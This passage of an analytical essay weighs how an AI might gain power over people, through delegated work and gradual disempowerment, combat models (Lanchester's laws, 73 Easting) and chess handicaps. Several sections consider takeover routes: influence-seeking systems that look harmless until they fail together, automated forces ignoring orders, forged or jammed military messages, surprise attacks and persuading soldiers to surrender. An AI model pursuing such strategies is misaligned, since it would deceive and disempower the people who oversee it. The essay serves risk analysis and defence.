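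Predictions about what AI can't do have also held up poorly. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's impact on real software engineering appeared to be modest. In a 2026 note, Narayanan reports that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. But he also reports that these companies release software only moderately faster and still need engineers, and that any benefit to users remains unclear. This supports his view of what happens after AI gains an ability. The record since 2024 is a good reason to distrust claims that a mental task is beyond AI, but a weaker reason to expect that each new ability will quickly change the world.

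Narayanan has since stated more clearly when his argument might fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, such as AI systems that improve themselves. His note explains that the human share of the work slows progress but keeps people in control, and that a closed loop in which AI builds better AI without people could end that. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani call resilience the most neglected defence.

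### Five limits on thought, and how they loosen

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, classifies what limits intelligence. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns, the gain from adding a little more of one ingredient. A project with too little data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. The last column of the table below shows how each limit might change.

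| Limit | Amodei's example | How it might loosen |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed | New methods replace some experiments on live animals |
| Missing data | Physicists can't choose between theories without more results from particle accelerators | AI helps people build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies orbiting one another far ahead | Better instruments make some complex systems easier to control |
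| Human constraints | Laws require clinical trials | Better science makes some trials unnecessary |
| Physical law | Nothing travels faster than light | It doesn't |

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back at first, but he expects it to find ways around most of them later. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He infers that they lacked insight rather than data, and he thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. If he is right, limits that protect people early in a conflict might not protect them years later.

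Amodei was writing about the benefits of AI, and the human constraints would affect a hostile system differently. The law itself wouldn't deter it, but it would have to avoid detection or overcome the people enforcing the law. Amodei doesn't offer the five limits as reassurance. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that the level of AI he described in 2024 is the level that raises "civilizational concerns" for him. Still, getting around a limit often involves physical work. An AI that needed a new laboratory to get a missing measurement would first have to build one or get access to someone else's, giving people time to notice.

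## The case that power comes through production and institutions

A company may put an AI in charge of one of its laboratories, so an AI that needs a laboratory may not have to build one or break into one. People who hold the third view expect AI to gain most of its power this way, without having to outwit anyone in a fight. They think AI will be given work because it will do it better or more cheaply, and that money and authority come with the work.

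### Intelligence and authority

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a reply to his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains. Somebody objected that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, and Patel adds that it would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The definition made intelligence another word for power. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel suggests that height might even predict extreme power better than this kind of intelligence does.

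He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they isolate strategic reasoning and reward it. In the real world, power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and it gives the president authority. Training an AI to write excellent code doesn't give it this kind of authority.

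Cognitive ability matters more for whole societies than for individuals. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that IQ predicts a person's income only modestly but that a country's average IQ predicts its success strongly. The explanation is that able people make those around them more productive by cooperating, saving and building things together. Suppose ten extra IQ points raise a person's own income by 10%, and ten extra points across a whole country raise everyone's income by a further 50%. A person with ten more points than a neighbour would then earn 10% more, but people in a country with a ten-point higher average would earn 65% more than people elsewhere. Part of the real correlation probably arises because rich countries have better schools and nutrition, which raise test scores.

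Patel cites Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. Britain had many people like Trevithick, and together they helped it build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat their rivals "in normal capitalist ways" and doesn't expect a single AI to out-think everyone.

### A nation of copies

The main objection is that an AI system would resemble a country like Britain more than a lone inventor like Trevithick. In a reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader imagines thousands of nearly identical copies of a very capable model, all pursuing the same goals. Human organisations have to combine people with different talents, and power usually goes to whoever is best at directing them, but each copy could have both a physicist's understanding and a politician's feel for people. The reader thinks humans would struggle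 to stop such a group, or perhaps even to detect what it was doing.

Patel's own evidence supports this objection. If ability brings power mainly through cooperation, minds that can copy themselves and share what they learn should gain far more power from their ability than a lone genius does. But copies of a model don't automatically work together. Two rival airlines might use the same model to set their fares, with each copy trying to win passengers from the other airline. Whether the copies would put a shared goal ahead of their employers' instructions depends on their motives, which can't be inferred from their intelligence.

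Patel also draws too sharp a contrast between out-thinking and out-competing. A retailer that predicts demand better than its rivals wins their customers and can use the profits to buy warehouses and lorries. Cognitive advantage can therefore become physical power through ordinary trade, at a pace that depends partly on how fast factories and robots can multiply. Patel is still right that an AI-run firm would depend on institutions that people still run, because it needs customers, suppliers and courts that enforce its contracts.

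### Losing control by degrees

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual loss of control and argues that an AI catastrophe probably won't begin with a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Trial and error makes machines good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crime, but helps much less with what people actually want, such as reducing actual crime. An automated police force that learned to suppress complaints would score well. For a while people would notice such failures and improve the measurements, but Christiano expects the systems to become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct. People would get richer, and there might never be a moment when most agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

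Christiano also describes a faster ending. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, and these would perform well because good performance is a way to get influence. They would make themselves useful and, like the AI in Bostrom's scenario, look harmless until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. This failure might come during a war or a natural disaster, or it might come quietly, when military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

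*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. Firms have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things they want, so firms produce those things. In the US, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers and firms would have less reason to serve them.

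The same applies to governments, which need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses this comparison to argue that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Norway, a partial counterexample, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if they are already in place.

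One remedy can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and a worse one, in which AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs.

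### Why the countermeasures might never start

When a firm gives its purchasing to an AI, it could take years for anyone to notice a problem. The contract is legal, the firm's costs fall, and its shareholders are pleased, so nobody has a reason to call the police. A bank, by contrast, notices fraud because money disappears.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, gives another reason for a slow response. It argues that workers will probably compete against teams of people and AI before competing against AI alone. An accountant might lose clients to another accountant with better software, which looks like ordinary competition.

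People who noticed gradual disempowerment would still have to coordinate to stop it, because a firm that kept people in charge might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down might fall behind its rivals. A bank, by contrast, can block a new kind of fraud by itself.

Delay also makes reversal harder. Suppose an agency with 1,000 officials gives AI a fifth of the remaining human work each year. Reversing this would mean finding people to do the work of 200 officials after one year, 672 after five years and 893 after ten. By then, many of the people who knew how to do the work would have retired. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they will eventually be unable to undo the change. Almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would then be an AI that didn't want it undone.

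Delegation that people agree to, even unwisely, becomes a takeover only if they try to take back control and fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. Dependence doesn't necessarily lead to disempowerment, because people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. For example, hospitals depend completely on electricity, but the power company doesn't run them.

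### What people had delegated by late 2026

AI companies have handed much of their own work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code added to the company's codebase at more than 80% in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that figure for April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, though Google's engineers still had to approve the code. The share is probably lower elsewhere. In a survey that EconoTimes also cites, technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025, but the survey covers an earlier period and uses a looser measure.

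A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but people there still choose most of the goals, and Anthropic says the increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In September the company published a broader measure. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning roughly that it does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the figure was below 1% in February and that Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Claude also did the grading. One instance studied how staff carried out each task, and another judged how automated it was.

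Anthropic has automated much of the supervision too. According to IT之家, a monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most urgent, about one in 2,000, to human reviewers. This may be a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but it means people learn about most problems only if the automated systems rank them correctly.

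Individuals can also delegate authority. Someone who connects a personal agent to a bank account and an email address lets it spend money and make promises in their name. The agent may do things they never intended. Each grant of authority is small, and the owner can cancel it.

The rise from below 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence that delegation can happen quickly, but much weaker evidence that people are losing control. Anthropic can still revoke Claude's access. Software is also unusually easy to delegate because tests can catch many mistakes, and putting an AI in charge of a factory or an army would be a much larger step.

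### Voters and institutions

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual loss of control leave out the people who would fight back. He says Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Textile workers in England smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. AI now often threatens the jobs of skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform global loss of control less likely.

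His examples also show how resistance can fail. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. He also expects AI to create its own supporters among companies, their employees and their suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues add that automated surveillance and policing could make protest much harder. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, while governments still need people to carry out their orders.

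In November 2026, voters could still block AI infrastructure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in ten US states to restrict construction of data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers. Only one town voted in the industry's favour. In Monterey Park, California, 88% of voters had already backed a citywide ban. Only another public vote can lift it, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

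Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes these votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. The voters weren't trying to prevent an AI takeover. This is encouraging for people who trust institutions, because voters can obstruct AI without understanding or even fearing it, and high electricity bills can lead them to act long before anyone agrees on whether AI has too much power.

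Texas provides evidence for both sides. The state exempts data centres from sales tax, which one research group projects will cost nearly $3.3 billion. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that economic power can win favourable policies. But Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's newly elected senator has called for ending the exemption, and its next governor for a moratorium on data centres until the legislature can pass restrictions.

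*How to Count AIs* (2026) relies on this kind of political control. It accepts that companies run by AI might accumulate a large share of the economy, but argues that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The ballot results support that argument for 2026, but they are weaker evidence of what would happen once a government depended on AI for most of its revenue and administration. Local restrictions also leave developers free to build in other towns or countries, and a town that votes against a data centre can still use AI that runs elsewhere.

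## How far quality offsets numbers in combat models

An AI that people had already put in charge of their factories and armies might never need to win a war. If it had to fight for control, it would probably start with far fewer machines than its opponents, so each machine would have to achieve much more than each of theirs. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated how much more effective each unit of a smaller force must be to match a larger one, and found that this depends on how the two sides fight. A Russian writer, M. Osipov, independently reached similar results.

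### Lanchester's two laws

Suppose side A has *A* fighters and side B has *B*, where a fighter can be a soldier, a tank or an aircraft. Each fighter on side A puts *a* enemies out of action per hour, and each fighter on side B puts *b* out of action, so *a* and *b* measure individual effectiveness. If all the fighters can see and aim at one another, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

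*dA/dt* = −*bB*

*dB/dt* = −*aA*

Here *dA/dt* is the rate at which *A* changes, and the minus sign means that it falls. In a very short time *h*, side A loses *bBh* fighters and side B loses *aAh*. To find out who wins, Lanchester's readers can follow the quantity *aA*², which after this short time becomes:

*a*(*A* − *bBh*)² = *aA*² − 2*abABh* + *ab*²*B*²*h*²

The last term contains *h*². If *h* is a thousandth of an hour, *h*² is a millionth, so this term is too small to matter, and *aA*² has fallen by 2*abABh*. Swapping the letters shows that *bB*² has fallen by the same amount. The difference *aA*² − *bB*² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, and the side that starts with the larger value still has fighters when the other has none. This result is called the square law because fighting strength is individual effectiveness times the square of numbers. Numbers are squared because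 extra fighters add to their own side's fire and also give the enemy more targets to divide its fire among.

In other battles, gunners fire into an area where they believe the enemy is, without aiming at anyone in particular. Their hits depend on how many of them are firing and on how many enemies the area contains:

*dA/dt* = −*bAB*

*dB/dt* = −*aAB*

The letters *a* and *b* now measure hits per shooter for each target in the area. In a short time *h*, side A loses *bABh* fighters and side B loses *aABh*, so *aA* and *bB* both fall by *abABh*. The difference *aA* − *bB* therefore stays constant, which gives the linear law, in which a side's fighting strength is its individual effectiveness times its numbers. The same law holds when fighters pair off in duels, because the larger side's spare fighters have to wait their turn.

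The choice of combat law can reverse the predicted result of a battle. The table shows a fight between 300 fighters and 950 opponents, in which each fighter is nine times as effective as each opponent.

| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 300 | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 9 × 300 = 2,700 |
| Strength of the 950 | 950² = 902,500 | 950 |
| Winner | The 950 | The 300 |
| Survivors | √92,500, or about 304 | 1,750 ÷ 9, or about 194 |
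| Enemies destroyed by the 300 for each loss of their own | 2.2 | 9 |

To win, a side outnumbered *k* to one needs fighters more than *k*² times as effective as the enemy's under the square law, and more than *k* times as effective under the linear law. The 300 are outnumbered by about 3.2 to one, so they would need to be just over ten times as effective to win a battle of aimed fire. If an AI's 1,000 combat robots faced 100,000 soldiers, each robot would need to be 10,000 times as effective as a soldier under the square law and 100 times as effective under the linear law.

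### Choosing where and whom to fight

A good commander can avoid fighting the whole enemy at once. Suppose the 300 fight the 950 as two groups of 475, one after the other. About 255 survive the first fight and about 200 the second, so they beat a force that would have destroyed them if it had stayed together. If they fight ten groups of 95 in turn, about 283 survive.

Dividing an opponent into ten equal groups and fighting them one at a time cuts its strength under the square law to a tenth. Even with no individual advantage, the 300 would almost match ten groups of 95 (90,000 against 90,250). Good decisions that achieved this would help a commander as much as making every fighter ten times as effective. Kokotajlo describes a political version of this method in his account of Cortés, who never had to fight everybody at once.

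Hiding also helps a small force. In an ambush, the attackers aim at targets they can see, while the victims fire into the area where they think the attackers are. The victims suffer losses as in the square law, and the attackers as in the linear law. Suppose ten attackers ambush 100 people, and each attacker is at first 100 times as effective as each victim. In an open battle, the two sides would draw. In the ambush, the attackers become harder to hit as their numbers fall, and they win with five left.

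Small forces can also look for places where only a few fighters can meet at a time, such as a narrow pass. Some ants that raid larger colonies for slaves seem to create these conditions by releasing chemicals that disrupt the defenders' coordination, which breaks the battle up into duels. An AI might try to do the same to an army by jamming or forging its messages.

A large opposing force could also choose how to fight. It will want to fight in the open, in daylight and at close range, where everyone can aim, and it can keep its units near enough to help one another. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, notes that concentrating forces stops helping once an extra unit needs more space to move and fire than is available. Lanchester's equations have no such limit, so they exaggerate the advantage of a very large force in a small space.

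### Jets, Mustangs and cheap robots

In the RAND Corporation report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) discuss how AI may change the cost of a given number of machines. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they use the square law to show how 950 cheap drones could defeat 300 autonomous fighters that are nine times as lethal.

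The figure of nine comes from the last year of the Second World War, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had a lethality advantage of roughly nine to one over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, the Mustangs would still win if they outnumbered the jets by slightly more than three to one. The RAND researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality anyone can get against a sophisticated opponent.

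Until now, the side that chose numbers over quality has usually had to spend more in total. Heitzenrater and colleagues think AI could reverse this. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat, life support or cockpit, and its owner can store it for years like a missile instead of flying it constantly for training. They estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. Three of these robotic fighters would then cost about 64% as much as one J-20.

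CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* cites a 1979 study in which Defense Department official Norman Augustine found that the price of a new American fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft. If the price rises tenfold, the same budget buys a tenth as many aircraft. Under Lanchester's square law, each one must then be 100 times as effective for the force to be as strong as before.

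The case for cheap aircraft depends heavily on whether air combat follows the square law or the linear law. For the price of one J-20, a government could buy 4.7 robots. Under the square law, those robots could beat an opponent up to 22 times as effective as each of them. Under the linear law, the limit is 4.7 times, so an aircraft with the Me 262's nine-to-one advantage would win at equal cost. Records from the Battle of Britain, the Pacific war and the Korean War show no square-law advantage from massing aircraft, and for one side larger numbers could even be a disadvantage. When many aircraft crowd the sky, their pilots can't all attack the same target. Cheap robots may still be a good purchase because they are easy to store and replace, but the square law probably overstates the advantage their numbers give them in the air.

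The RAND analysis suggests that an AI would struggle to take over with only a few brilliant machines. If cheap software can fly an aircraft well, the AI's opponents can also have competent pilots in large numbers. The analysis also suggests that an AI that already controls factories would be better placed, because it could have both numbers and good decisions.

### The Ardennes and Kursk

Analysts can test Lanchester's laws against daily figures from two Second World War battles, the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, dates the databases containing these figures to 1989 and 1996. Older records usually gave only each side's strength at the beginning and end of a battle. Such figures are compatible with either law, so researchers had to compare many battles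 and assume that everything except numbers was the same in each.

Lanchester's equations have fitted battle data poorly. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tried a wide range of values for the constants. They found that neither the square law nor the linear law fitted well or consistently did better than the other. The logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers and not on the enemy's, did no better. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) concludes that the tests failed.

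Researchers also disagreed about which law failed least. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010), a review of these tests, reports that Bracken favoured the linear law after looking at days 2 to 11 of the Ardennes campaign, while Hartley looked at all 32 days and favoured a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) also used the whole campaign, added data on air sorties, and found that neither of Lanchester's own laws fitted.

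The usual measure of fit is the share of the day-to-day variation in losses that a model accounts for. When Lucas and Turkes combined soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into one measure of strength, each law accounted for about 30% of the variation in the Ardennes and 10% at Kursk. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops fighting on a given day, the linear law accounted for 62% of the variation at Kursk, the logarithmic law for 54% and the square law for 29%.

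Splitting Kursk into four phases according to what the Germans were doing improved the fit most. The phases were attacking prepared defences, attacking hasty ones, defending against a counterattack, and withdrawing. Each of the three Lanchester laws then accounted for about 80% of the variation. A simpler model that ignored force sizes and predicted the average loss for each phase did equally well, so Lanchester's equations added almost nothing once the phase was known.

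Pincombe and colleagues found a possible reason in the German ammunition records. From the fourth to the fourteenth day of Kursk, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired was unrelated to the number of German soldiers in the battle. But when they multiplied this weight by the number of Soviet soldiers, the result tracked Soviet losses with a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). Losses followed the amount of shooting, which did not depend on the number of troops as Lanchester had assumed.

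Commanders also send more troops where they expect a harder fight, so the two sides' numbers rise and fall together and their effects are hard to separate. Pincombe and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing the ratio of losses with the ratio of forces. They found that the Soviets' share of the losses rose as their share of the troops rose, which is the opposite of what the square law predicts.

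*Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2005) adds a factor for the tactical situation and allows for a shift in time. The resulting fit is weak evidence that the square law describes what happened, because adding adjustable quantities almost always improves a fit. It seems more reasonable to treat both laws as descriptions of single fights in which everyone takes part. A campaign contains thousands of such fights, and most soldiers on a given day are in none of them. The *k*² rule is therefore a useful warning about attacking a concentrated enemy head-on, but a poor way to predict who will win a war.

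### Measuring the quality of an army

Trevor Dupuy, a soldier and historian, tried to measure quality directly. He calculated how well each side in a battle should have done, given its troops, weapons, terrain and position, and compared this with what happened. If a force did 20% better than he calculated, he gave it a combat effectiveness value of 1.2. That was roughly his figure for the German army against the Americans and British in the Second World War, meaning 100 German soldiers were worth about 120 of their opponents. Under the square law, a force facing 20% more soldiers than it has needs individual effectiveness 1.44 times as great to match them.

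Critics objected that Dupuy's value for troop quality is what remains after he has accounted for everything else. If he overrated a tank or missed a shortage of fuel, the error would show up as a difference in troop quality. Using this value to explain a victory is circular unless values from some battles predict the results of others. Critics also argued that his sample contained too many elite German divisions.

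Even if Dupuy was right, the German advantage was far too small to save Germany from opponents with more men and machines. His figures suggest that when two professional armies have similar weapons, differences in skill are worth tens of per cent rather than factors of ten. We can't infer the limit for an AI from these figures, because all the commanders he compared were human.

In *Military Power* (2004), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that an army's quality lies in how it uses its troops and weapons, which he calls force employment. He argues that by 1918 armies had learned to survive modern firepower by dispersing, using cover, moving in small groups while others fired to suppress the enemy, and coordinating infantry with artillery and tanks. Armies that master these methods can survive against better weapons, while armies that don't suffer heavy losses. In Operation Goodwood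 in 1944, for example, German defenders in deep, well-prepared positions stopped a British attack that had many more tanks and command of the air.

### Refighting the battle of 73 Easting

Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, treats the 1991 Gulf War as an unusual opportunity to separate the effects of skill from those of technology. The American-led coalition lost only 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times as high. The best published forecast before the Gulf War overestimated the coalition's losses threefold, and most forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of ten.

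On 26 February, in a sandstorm, an American cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans attacked with 68 armoured vehicles and destroyed 113 Iraqi ones, losing one to Iraqi fire and one to friendly fire. If everyone had fought at once under the square law, each American vehicle would have been about 95 times as effective as each Iraqi one, enough to beat a force almost ten times as large. That 95-to-one ratio is far above the nine-to-one limit that the RAND researchers suggest for a sophisticated opponent.

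The Iraqis had made basic mistakes. They piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground, which gave away their positions without stopping American shells. Their forward observers failed to warn the main force that an attack was coming. After weeks of bombing, many crews had also got used to leaving their vehicles and sheltering whenever they heard explosions, so some tanks were empty when the Americans arrived.

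The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the government, reconstructed the battle in a computer simulation. They could then change one factor at a time and rerun the battle.

| Change from the historical battle | Simulated American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| No change | 2 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
| The Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
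| The Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in | About 2 |
| The Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| The Americans have no thermal sights, and the Iraqis receive a warning | 39 |
| The Americans have neither thermal sights nor command of the air | 40 |
| The American formation is strung out after its long approach | More than 25 |

In the simulation with both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, even though they kept all their better equipment. Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30, so the American exchange ratio fell from 43 to about 0.6.

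Thermal sights let the Americans see more than 1,600 metres farther than the Iraqis in the sandstorm. When the simulated Iraqis dug in below ground level, the Americans had nothing to shoot at until the two sides were close enough for both to see. Advance warning gave the Iraqi crews time to get back into their vehicles. Making only one of these corrections helped little, because either mistake was enough to let the Americans win with few losses.

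Skill and technology therefore multiplied each other's effects. American technology was devastating only when defenders made mistakes and attackers were skilled enough to exploit them. Biddle concludes that better weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but matter much less between equally skilled ones. He adds that in hundreds of exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern M1A1 tanks almost always lost to a highly trained opposing force that simulated the older T-72.

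Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replies to the political scientist Daryl Press, who thought that either skill or technology would have been enough to produce a one-sided victory. Press cited the fighting at the Burqan oil field, where US Marines with older equipment beat an Iraqi attack without loss, and at Wadi al-Batin, where in his view the M1 was nearly invulnerable even at short range. Biddle answers that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is normally much safer than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi T-72s scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, but the Iraqis still knocked out four M1s.

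Press and Biddle disagree partly about what needs explaining. Press asked why the coalition won so easily, and Biddle asked why its losses were lower than those of any comparable attacker in history. Skill alone might explain an easy victory, as it did for Israel in 1967, without explaining a loss rate a tenth of Israel's.

The Iraqis would have had to fight much better to match the simulated results. Biddle explains in his reply that the software gives all troops American levels of performance unless the analysts add specific mistakes. The run in which the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles therefore shows what American-quality crews could have done with Iraqi equipment. A real Iraqi brigade that dug better holes and posted better lookouts would still have shot badly. The simulations also model only one battle, fought in an open desert that suited long-range weapons.

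The most encouraging result for a contest with an AI is that decades-old methods would have saved the defenders, even without equipment to match the attacker's. A society that gets the basics right, such as securing its computers and keeping its alarm systems working, might deny an AI many of its easiest victories.

A much smarter attacker might find mistakes that no human would recognise. "Error-free" in these simulations means free of the errors that American officers know how to avoid. If a superhuman planner could see a dozen more in any human defence, the result might look more like the real Battle of 73 Easting than the corrected simulation. The simulations show that undiscovered mistakes would be extremely damaging to the defender, but they don't show how many remain for an AI to find.

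### Surprise, surrender and new weapons

Lanchester's equations have no term for how well a commander thinks. Good decisions affect the modeled outcome indirectly, by making each fighter more effective, bringing more fighters into the fight, or splitting up the enemy. The equations also cover only the period from when both sides are shooting until one side has nobody left, so they omit much of what a superior mind might exploit.

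A surprise attack can change the result before the equations apply. In the earlier example, the 950 beat the 300 under the square law. If the 300 destroy 100 of them before anyone fires back, the remaining 850 have a strength of 722,500 against the 300's 810,000, and the 300 win with about 99 left. Destroying just 51 would be enough for a very narrow victory. Longer odds require a much more destructive surprise attack. Against 9,500 equally weak opponents, the 300 would have to destroy more than 8,600 before the opponents fired back.

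Most armies also surrender or retreat long before everyone is dead. Suppose the 950 surrender after losing 30% of their soldiers, which leaves 665. By then the 300 have lost roughly a third and are down to about 197. If the 300 are robots that keep fighting, they win a battle they would have lost had both sides fought to the end. A force without fear could therefore beat a larger one without being any better at killing. Iraqi conscripts near the Saudi border surrendered in large numbers in 1991, though Biddle notes that the Republican Guard stood and fought. An AI that could persuade soldiers that their cause was hopeless, or that their leaders had already surrendered, might not have to fight most of them.

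A human army can also retreat instead of fighting to the death, giving up territory to gain time and then returning with more troops or better methods. Lanchester's equations leave out this possibility, so they underestimate a defender who can recover from losing the first few battles. They also underestimate an attacker who can win without fighting.

New weapons create a larger problem for the models because they change *a* and *b*. Lanchester's equations set no limit on either value, and the Me 262's nine-to-one advantage is only one historical example. Some weapons don't fit the equations at all. A nuclear weapon can destroy a concentrated army at once, so adding troops to that army increases its potential losses without improving its chance of winning. An AI would still need enough of a new weapon to use it, but if it could build them in time, the advantage that the square law gives larger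 forces would do little to protect the people who outnumbered it.

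## Chess and Go against handicaps

A stronger player can give up pieces until a game is even, which shows how much material a given lead in skill is worth. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The blogger titotal, a casual chess player, writes in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that Miles thinks the details of such a fight don't matter, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". titotal tested this by playing a superhuman opponent that started with fewer pieces.

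### An extra queen

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. Every 400-point gap multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten, so someone rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%, and someone rated 800 points above should score about 99%. A master is rated about 2200. The top player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2853, and the chess engine Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3549. titotal, who was rated about 1100, would have about one chance in 1.3 million in an ordinary game against Stockfish.

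Players conventionally count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine, so a full set is worth 39 points without the king. titotal kept a full set and removed some of Stockfish's pieces.

| Stockfish's missing pieces | Stockfish's points | titotal's approximate win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | 34 | 2% |
| Two bishops | 33 | 50% |
| A queen | 30 | 90% |

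The samples were small. titotal played ten games with the extra queen and four with the extra bishops, and needed about 50 games to win once with the extra rook.

titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. If both sides lose all their knights and bishops, a lead of 39 points to 30 becomes 27 to 18, which is a lead of 50% instead of 30%. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left with which to set traps. The extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in a corner, behind other pieces. Until it came out, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and by then most of the lead had usually gone. Lanchester's square law similarly counts only the troops who are in the fight.

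Using a material lead also takes some skill. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, the title below grandmaster. To an average eight-year-old it is worth perhaps 50, since children often lose a piece by accident anyway.

### Engines that play for mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this test. It searches for the move that does best against perfect replies, which works well in an equal position. When it is a queen down, every move loses to perfect replies, and its search does not favor the move a person would find hardest to answer.

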